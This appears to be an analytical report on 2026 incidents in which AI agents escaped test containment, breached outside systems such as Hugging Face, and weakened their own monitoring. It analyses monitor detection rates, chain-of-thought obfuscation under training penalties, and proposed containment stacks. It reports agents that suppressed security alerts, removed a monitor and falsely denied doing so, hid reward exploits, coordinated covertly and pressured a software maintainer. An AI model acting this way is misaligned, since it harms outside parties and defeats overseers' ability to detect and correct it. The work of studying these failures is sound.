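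| AI review | A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | None, but it sees only 5% of what the first screening passes |
| Investigation | An AI agent reconstructs the case, reading older transcripts and running code if necessary | None, but it sees only cases flagged by the AI review |
| Comparison with outside evidence | An AI investigator checks the transcript against network logs, system records and past incidents | Workloads that OpenAI considers less sensitive |

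The stages that OpenAI calls layers do not make up for each other's misses, because a harmful case that one stage dismisses normally never reaches the later ones. If, for example, the four stages correctly pass on 95%, 90%, 90% and 95% of the harmful cases that reach them, only 73% of harmful cases lead to an alert, even though no stage misses more than one in ten. The later stages help by removing false alarms before anyone is alerted.

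OpenAI set the probes to flag too much rather than too little. It also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag, because it is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. This sampling catches few additional harmful cases. If the probes miss 10% of harmful cases and the reviewer catches every one it reads, sampling lowers the miss rate only to 9.5%.

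The sample's main use is to measure how much the probes miss. Each missed case found in the sample represents about twenty in total. Measuring how often the probes miss rare harms takes a long time, though. If the reviewer finds nothing in the sample for 60 days, the probes could still plausibly have missed as many as 60 cases, or one a day. The sample also cannot reveal cases that both the probes and the reviewer fail to recognize, so correlated failure would make the probes look better than they are.

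The sample takes up a lot of the reviewer's time. If the probes flag 2% of activity, the reviewer reads that 2% and another 4.9% from the sample, so about 70% of what it reads is activity the probes did not flag.

Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer, which gives fuller review but costs more. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. That might mean they flag too much of this activity to save any work, or that OpenAI does not want to rely on them where a miss would be especially serious. The reviewer checks these agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes, which would prevent a long turn from delaying review for hours.

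The last stage is useful because a transcript may not contain the evidence that an investigator needs. An agent might write that it stayed inside its test environment, while the network log shows an outside connection. Xu found the same limit in experiments with monitors that had only one record to judge. To save resources, OpenAI skips the comparison for less sensitive workloads and lets the investigator from the previous stage alert people directly, so it relies more on the agent's own transcript. OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning also recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

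### Alerts that wait for office hours

High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training staff within 15 minutes, but only where the company has turned paging on. Diario TI reports that alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour, alerts from internal Codex traffic page no one, and alerts from other activity page staff only during working hours. OpenAI says there are too many false alarms to page staff around the clock for every alert. It faces the same limit on reviewers' time as the software company with 1,009 alarms a day.

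Codex traffic gets full AI review and the comparison with outside evidence, so detection should be relatively strong, but the response may be slow. Some critical alerts can pause the activity automatically, which matters most where nobody is on call. At the end of October, OpenAI was still working on a safeguard that would pause activity whenever nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

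OpenAI provides less human oversight for customers. It runs a version of the system on some external use of its most capable models, but its staff do not routinely review the flagged cases. The system can pause a conversation and show the user what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. A software company that bought such an agent would still need its own engineer on duty.

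### A replay and a live case

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded behavior of the agents in the July incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

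Even if the alert had come ten hours later, more than twenty hours would have remained. But OpenAI had strengthened the monitors because of this incident and knew what they had to find, so success on this case is the least one would expect. Nobody has published an independent check of the result. The agents were also recorded, so they could not change their behavior in response to the new monitors.

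The replay also did not test whether a person would have acted. The July incident began in evaluations, and under the paging rules that Diario TI describes, alerts from evaluations outside frontier training would page staff only during working hours. If such an alert arrived at 18:00 on a Friday without triggering an automatic pause, and the engineer first saw it at 9:00 on Monday, 63 hours would have passed, more than twice the 30-hour margin.

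A live case in September is better evidence about the whole chain. A model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened containment. The alert reached a person quickly during real work, among the day's other alerts. But this happened in frontier training, where OpenAI pages people at any hour, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a Codex alert at night.

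One success is also little evidence of a high detection rate. A monitor that catches only 10% of such breaches has a 10% chance of catching the first one. OpenAI could not have reported a breach it never noticed, so a list of detected cases tends to make any monitor look good.

OpenAI has more systematic tests, which use recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases in these tests than monitors built on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol. OpenAI did not publish the detection rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how many harmful cases the monitors would miss.

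If OpenAI also uses Sol for its routine monitoring, the monitor is now older and less capable than GPT-6 Astra, one of the agents it oversees. A weaker monitor may still be adequate, since checking an action can be easier than planning it, and a different model may be less likely to share the agent's mistakes. But the company would need to test the monitor again with each new agent, because Engels and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed overseer can fall behind quickly.

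### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Two OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring while doing ordinary engineering work. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates the cases to October 3 and October 6. Neither led to a breach of an outside website or service.

In the first case, an employee told an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol not to send messages about its task. The agent applied this instruction to security alerts and suppressed them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one received them, so no one could respond in time.

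In the second case, a GPT-6 Astra agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's monitoring and left it with no coverage. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent falsely said no. The agent in the first case had told its user only that it had sent no messages. A company therefore cannot use an agent's own report to confirm that monitoring is still on, and needs a check that the agent does not control.

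OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent stayed monitored but launched a new workload that did not inherit the monitor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. This gap can grow quickly. Suppose employees start 100 monitored sessions, and one session launches 200 unmonitored agents that each do as much work as a session. The company would then be monitoring every session that people start but only a third of all agent activity.

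OpenAI's coverage rules could leave a similar gap. The August requirement applied to training and evaluations of models at least as capable as Sol, so evaluations of weaker models did not require monitoring. But a much stronger agent may write and run such an evaluation and give it access to files or servers, which could create risks beyond those of the weaker model. The rule should therefore also depend on the most capable model that can influence the work and on what the work can access.

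Neither October case received P0, OpenAI's highest severity rating and the only one that pages the security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically. A lower rating is understandable if it reflects the immediate damage, since no outsider was harmed. But turning off a monitor increases the chance that later harms go unnoticed. For example, if a program would cause two serious harms a year without monitoring, and its monitor and responders would normally stop half of them, losing the monitor for a year means one additional serious harm. A severity rating should include that expected harm even if none has occurred yet.

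It is also unclear whether a higher rating would have alerted anyone to a Codex session. Help Net Security reports that P0 alerts page staff immediately, but Diario TI reports that paging was off for internal Codex traffic at the end of October. OpenAI may still page staff for the most serious cases, or the rules may have changed between the two reports.

OpenAI's first fix was to give Auto-Review, an automatic reviewer that it requires for all internal Codex use, specific instructions to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, so the October cases exposed a weakness in the reviewer as well as in the agents. More specific instructions may well help, as they did in Xu's experiments, but Auto-Review still has to recognize each attempt.

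Under a further OpenAI plan, each category of work will need its own safety case showing how it is monitored, and an automatic system will shut down any workload that does not meet this requirement. This is a stronger remedy if the system checks whether a monitor is actually running, because the system does not have to work out why a monitor is missing. Terminating these workloads also follows the rule in nuclear safety that a plant should not run while one of its required defenses is absent. A safety case for a whole category would not be enough by itself, because an agent could launch a workload that differs from the one the safety case describes.

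OpenAI does not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for the agents' behavior. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have a tendency to avoid it. To investigate, OpenAI plans to compare paired test cases, rerun the agents from the same point and examine their internal activity. Training that explains the rules better could be enough for an agent that misunderstood them, but not for one that tends to evade monitors. Automatically terminating unmonitored work is useful in both cases, so OpenAI need not wait for an explanation before introducing it.

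### Why a flag does not change the reward

When a monitor flags misbehavior during reinforcement learning, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data, because a model penalized for what it writes in its chain of thought can learn to hide its misconduct instead of stopping it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit rewards while concealing this in their reasoning.

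Suppose honest work on a task earns an average reward of 6, while cheating earns 10. The developer subtracts 8 from the reward whenever the monitor flags the model. The monitor catches 90% of cheating when the model writes out its plan, but only 20% when it does not.

| Behavior | Reward without penalty | Chance of a flag | Average reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 6 | 0% | 6.0 |
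| Cheating with a written plan | 10 | 90% | 2.8 |
| Cheating with a hidden plan | 10 | 20% | 8.4 |

If a developer penalizes flagged cheating, hidden cheating earns the most reward, so training pushes the model toward it. The number of flags then falls, and the developer may think the model has improved.

Removing flagged examples from the training data would cause a similar problem. Suppose the model cheats 100 times and writes out its plan in 80 of those cases. At the same detection rates, the monitor flags 72 of these and 4 of the 20 hidden cases. If the developer removes all the flagged examples, 24 cases remain, and 16 of them are hidden. Hidden cases rise from 20% to 67% of the cheating that the model learns from.

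Leaving the reward alone means the model is still rewarded for cheating, so the developer has to fix the task or grader that made cheating worthwhile. If a better grader gives cheating a reward of 3, honest work earns the highest reward whether or not the model writes out its plan. OpenAI's September guidelines take this approach. They recommend cleaning up training data and tuning graders to penalize attempts to exploit the test environment, but they say automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought. The grader then scores only the model's actions, while the monitor can still read its reasoning.

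The separation is not complete. OpenAI writes in *How we measure alignment* that it tracks misalignment flags during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. If engineers keep modifying a run until the flags disappear, they may select a model that is good at avoiding flags, even though no flag ever changed a reward. This selects for avoidance much more weakly than a penalty on every example would. A developer could keep one monitor out of these decisions and use it only to check the result. Anthropic does something similar for cheating during training, with a separate monitor that it says it does not train its models against.

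OpenAI runs the monitors asynchronously, so training continues while they investigate. This makes training faster, but a harmful action can take effect before the monitors finish, so containment has to limit the damage in the meantime. Developers can still leave rewards alone, because they can stop a dangerous run without using the flag as a training signal.

Even without such penalties, the chain of thought may become less useful to monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading such monitors in some tests, but that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch specific attempts at sabotage or escape.

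This makes a drop in flags harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol, and OpenAI cites this as evidence that Astra is better aligned. If the monitor caught 80% of serious misbehavior by both models, Astra would have misbehaved about half as often. But if it caught 80% of Sol's misbehavior and 40% of Astra's, the two would have misbehaved about equally often. The monitor could also see actions, so such a large drop in its detection rate may be unlikely, but OpenAI would need to know the rate for each model to rule it out.

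Reading a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it had access to the chain of thought and about 50% when it did not. The model's justification may have led the monitor to classify the actions as acceptable. Carlucci and colleagues had a similar concern that an agent's explanation might sway a human reviewer. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raised a flag. This would use more computing power and produce more false alarms, and OpenAI already has too many false alarms to page people at night.

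## Incident reports from 2026

During 2026, several AI developers found that agents in their cybersecurity tests had entered the computer systems of real organizations. Such tests help developers choose the safeguards for later use. The developers had switched some safeguards off to measure the agents' skill accurately, which left containment, monitoring and the staff on duty to prevent harm. The incidents differed in which of these was missing, weak or late.

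### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), each agent was contained in its own isolated environment without direct internet access, and a security monitor watched the research network. The filters that stop dangerous cyber requests from customers were off because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The monitors that read a model's reasoning mainly covered internal coding and did not cover this test.

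The agents were less isolated than they appeared, because they shared a service for installing software that had its own internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the service did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents that were supposed to work alone noticed each other there and began leaving messages, and they later used the service to reach the internet. OpenAI had let both the boundary between the agents and the boundary around the whole group depend on this one service.

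The agents could act for days because OpenAI's staff did not decide to stop despite a series of warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The leaders of the July response do not know about the message board |
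| June 27 | The security monitor flags network scanning, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find signs of an administrator-level takeover of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilds the service, closes the known routes and resumes cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a breach by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
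| July 19 | The security monitor flags unusual account activity | OpenAI stops the tests and finds the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

The alarms of June 27 and July 5 were correct, so a more sensitive monitor would have made no difference on those days. Oversight was the weak layer, because the responders in June had recognized that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the people in charge a week later did not learn of this. An engineer who knows only that a service has crashed will repair it, but would have good reason to stop the tests if they also knew that agents had been using it to reach the internet for almost six weeks.

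The repair held for only a few hours of testing. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, about three hours after the first runs that METR examined had begun. Rebuilding the service had erased the messages but left the model unchanged. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication became more common over one of the training runs that produced this model. OpenAI restarted with at least tens of thousands of agents, when a more cautious approach would have been to run a few under close watch and see whether they looked for another way out.

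The agents extracted the first internal data from Hugging Face just over three days later. OpenAI's next alert came after eleven and a half days. Even a review every 48 hours could have been early enough if the reviewer had recognized the problem.

The July 19 alert was also about something else, a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. No OpenAI safeguard is known to have ended the breach at Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs ended together early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible.

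OpenAI acted within a day of understanding what had happened, but stopping everything took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with this family of research models was shut down, but the shutdown had missed another version, which OpenAI stopped on July 29 after finding it still running.

### Containment in place of monitoring

OpenAI relied on containment instead of monitoring the agents' reasoning. Measuring skill can justify turning off filters, but a monitor that read the agents' reasoning without interfering would not have lowered their scores. It would probably have flagged a lot, since METR reports that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined it anyway. OpenAI's replay of the July records also suggests that such monitors would have helped.

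The agents' own restraint could have been another layer, but of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same model, so their decisions were hardly independent, and they also encouraged each other. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

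OpenAI has since found that the instructions and software it uses for customers can make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The result is preliminary and comes from a test OpenAI wrote after the incident. A hundredfold reduction would turn 1,200 misbehaving agents into 12, but those 12 could still pool their discoveries if they shared a service.

The choice of tasks made containment harder. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to find the board. A company can therefore make containment easier by removing impossible tasks and limiting how long an agent may try.

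Weak containment also threatened the accuracy of the measurement. Within hours, the agents had found a shortcut to the correct answers, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted them. The agents kept going on the mistaken assumption that the grader also checked how they had found each answer. If they had submitted the answers, their ExploitGym scores could have greatly overstated their skill, making any comparison with a company's evaluation threshold unreliable.

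### What the investigators could establish

OpenAI investigated with the help of the security company CrowdStrike. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood also spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack. To check whether records were missing, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. The records are therefore strong evidence of what the agents did between July 7 and July 13.

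It says much less about OpenAI's layers. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the scope also excluded the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's systems after July 13. The evidence for the sequence of missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Its admissions are fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent its own mistakes, but nobody outside the company has checked whether there were other warnings.

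METR also had far too much material to read, so it gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied. The researchers checked samples by hand, but an AI reviewer may still excuse actions it would have taken itself.

The two investigations also disagree about the records. METR found at least 96 records, about 7%, in which agents made a command appear to produce a result that it had not produced. All were small, obvious trials. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may be describing different logs, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

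OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. A commenter on the LessWrong version criticized these terms and asked for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR acknowledges that its wish to keep companies willing to share information influenced its drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less need to worry about losing future access.

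### One fault in several companies' tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had entered the systems of a real organization. According to CyberScoop, the incidents involved six runs, all connected with one outside testing firm, Irregular. Four of the six runs affected the same organization (Willison, 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*).

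In these cases containment was missing from the start. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the environment connected to the internet. Stronger isolation software would have helped at OpenAI, where the agents had to break through a boundary, but at Irregular somebody needed to check that the isolation was on.

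The mistake also weakened the models' caution. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, explain that the agents treated real systems as part of the exercise because they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. This false statement damaged two safety layers, because staff relied on a boundary that did not exist and the agents had a reason to disregard signs that their targets were real. Even so, a newer model stopped when it concluded that its target was probably real, while an older one reached the same conclusion and continued.

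Anthropic did not find the earliest of the three incidents, which dated from April, until July. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) draws on Reuters reports to describe a fourth incident, from January, which occurred in sessions that Anthropic's review had left out. Anthropic disclosed this incident on September 9. It asked METR to investigate independently. A company that searches its old records needs to know how much the search covers, just as it does for a live monitor.

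Six of the 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor estimate of how often a model will attack a real target it can reach. To estimate that, Anthropic would have to count only the runs in which the connection was open and the agent came across a real system, and there may have been far fewer of those.

Other developers had the same problem. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three organizations during tests by Irregular in May. Google said the model stopped in all three cases, though only after gaining access, and Raftari found no public technical report that would let outsiders examine this. According to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also had incidents in tests with Irregular and described them as separate from the Hugging Face incident.

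Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue, a common cause across companies. Each developer could have monitored its own network perfectly and still been exposed, because the fault lay in an environment that another firm ran for all of them. When developers share a testing firm, one repair can protect every customer. But until someone finds the fault, all the customers are exposed, and they may reassure each other by reporting no problems.

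After the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, Lowenstein's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* warned that two cases in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Later disclosures involved more companies, but those that came from the same issue at Irregular revealed no new fault. They are good evidence that one weak supplier can expose much of the industry, but they provide little evidence on whether the developers' own test environments share the weakness.

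Before each run, a developer could have a program inside the test environment try to contact an outside server that the developer controls. If the contact succeeds in a test meant to be offline, the run does not start. This check would not have been enough at OpenAI, where direct internet access was blocked but the agents found an indirect route.

### Full capability tests at the UK institute

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 122 cybersecurity runs in which agents had internet access and some safeguards were off. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. According to Lu and Bengio, AISI had disabled the model providers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full capability.

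A filter can hide the skill that a test is supposed to measure. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and a company requires strong safeguards for any model that scores above 50%. If a filter blocks nine attempts in ten, the model scores about 6% and looks harmless. The company might then relax its safeguards, even though one of them caused the low score. The score would also be useless for predicting what an attacker could do with a stolen, unfiltered copy of the model.

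Turning off a filter removes a layer of protection, so the tester has to replace it. A replacement restores the protection if it misses no more than the filter did and fails independently of containment, but the tester can use it only if it doesn't affect the test score. Limits on where an agent can act usually meet this last condition better than limits on what it may attempt. For example, a list of approved destinations lets an agent use all its skill against the practice target while the network blocks all other connections.

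AISI's tests allowed internet access, so containment could not be complete. This made live monitoring, and having someone able to stop a run at once, much more important. Lu and Bengio write that AISI detected and contained the activity only after agents had interacted with real people and organizations. One agent used a false pretext to submit harmful code to a real public software project unrelated to the test, which left the project's maintainer as one of the last layers of protection. The agent then used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, and continued after someone had identified the code as harmful.

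AISI both ran the tests and reported the results. Its figures can show that such behavior occurs under these conditions and roughly how often. The rate was 8.2% (10 of 122 runs), but if the runs were independent, a true rate from about 4% to 15% would be plausible. The 19 actions occurred in those 10 runs, almost two per run, so they are not 19 separate failures.

These reports don't give a failure rate for deployed models. The rate per session is probably much lower in ordinary use, because customers normally use a model with its filters on and most don't ask it to attack anything. Ordinary use could still produce as many incidents. If one session in 100,000 led to an unsanctioned action, ten million sessions would produce 100 such actions.

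Lu and Bengio describe a case from ordinary use in which a man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled the reservation of the person at the front. He had not asked for that and told the agent to reverse it, but the agent could not. The gym's booking system lacked a basic safety layer, a check on whether the agent had the right to cancel someone else's place. One case does not show how often this happens, but it does show that unsanctioned actions also occur outside hacking tests.

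### What the remedies cover

Raftari proposes a "Boundary Assurance Stack" of five layers for testing capable agents. The first is a machine-readable list of what an agent may do, including an approved way to give up. The others are minimal permissions, independent containment, monitoring of actions and their effects, and a response team with authority to stop every related run. A named person is accountable for each layer. The table compares the stack with changes OpenAI and Anthropic have made or begun.

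| Gap | Developers' changes | Boundary Assurance Stack |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assumes containment, but it is off | Anthropic validates environments before a test | Testers measure connections before and during every run |
| Several boundaries depend on one service | OpenAI removed the shared service and added two separate layers of network isolation | A system the agent cannot control enforces the network limits |
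| Separate runs share discoveries | OpenAI removed the shared credential and is defining when staff must escalate such contact | Each run has its own credentials, and a monitor compares runs |
| Agents persist with impossible tasks | Anthropic checks that tasks are solvable | Agents can report that they are blocked, and repeated failure leads to review |
| Staff see a warning but do not stop | OpenAI is defining who decides and which signs require action | Testers set the stop conditions in advance |

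Raftari's proposal covers connections between runs more fully than either company's list, and those connections mattered a great deal at OpenAI. It combines six warning signs into one estimate of risk: repeated failure, probing of boundaries, unexpected outside contact, communication between runs, new privileges and loss of monitoring. One threshold would pause a run for review and a higher one would end it. OpenAI's agents had shown at least four of the six signs by June 27, so a system that received them all might well have stopped the tests two weeks before the breach.

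That is easy to say in hindsight, and there could be many false alarms. For 22% of the ExploitGym tasks, no OpenAI model had ever found a solution, so repeated failure would have been common even among agents that stayed within bounds. Raftari treats false stops as something to measure and says that an unmanageable number would count against the proposal. If agents have an approved way to give up, they may also use it on hard tasks they could have solved, and the test would then understate their skill.

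Raftari's method for scoring a whole stack needs more work. It scores scope, identity, network, storage, monitoring and response from 0 to 1, then takes the lowest score or, if failures are roughly independent, the product. The product suits separate routes that must all be closed, but not layers that back each other up, because their miss rates multiply instead. Two such layers that each work 90% of the time would score 0.81, so adding the second would appear to reduce protection.

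The proposal has no test results yet, but Raftari describes an experiment that would add the layers one at a time in a simulated company network with no route to real systems. In some trials the network would be sealed but contain weaknesses, as at OpenAI. In others it would be described as offline while a decoy network was reachable, as in Irregular's tests. The experiment would be valuable because it could show how much each layer adds to the ones already there, and it would test the two kinds of failure separately.

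OpenAI's changes have been tested more, both in the replay and in the September breach. Containment failed again in September, but the monitors caught the breach within minutes, which supports the expanded monitoring more than the new isolation. The October cases, in which agents silenced or removed monitors during routine work, support Raftari's requirement that an agent under test have no access to monitoring or stop controls.

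Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models while it made its changes. The changes include classifiers that block suspicious actions as they happen, end the task and alert a person. Unlike a search of old records, these classifiers can act before harm occurs. Raftari gives no test results for these measures.

Three US agencies published recommended practices on October 16: the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Guidance from outside the companies is a sensible response to a fault like Irregular's, which involved more than one company and which no single customer was well placed to see. It can also create a common cause of failure, because developers who all work from one list may all neglect whatever it omits. Testing the practices would require comparing how often tests go wrong with and without them.

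### Which incidents become public

The public learns about a breach only if someone notices it and someone discloses it. Hugging Face is a technology company that can detect an intruder and is willing to announce one. According to The State of AI, two of the three organizations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed anything. Anthropic found the incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Google reportedly made no public disclosure at first because it judged that the affected organizations had suffered no damage.

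If only one victim in three noticed, and developers never searched their own records, about two-thirds of such breaches would stay unknown. Three organizations are too few to estimate the real share, but relying on victims to notice would clearly undercount breaches. This makes comparisons between companies unreliable, because a developer that reviews 141,006 runs and reports three incidents looks worse than one that reviews no runs and reports no incidents.

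Disclosed incidents come disproportionately from cybersecurity tests. Agents in these tests have hacking tasks and fewer safeguards, and a break-in leaves traces that a victim can report. A less visible failure, such as an agent gradually weakening a company's code, might never be reported.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. To estimate how well a safety stack works, companies would also need to log the cases in which a layer stopped an agent and the number of runs in which nothing happened, because an investigator who sees only breaches can learn how a stack failed but not whether it usually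 works.
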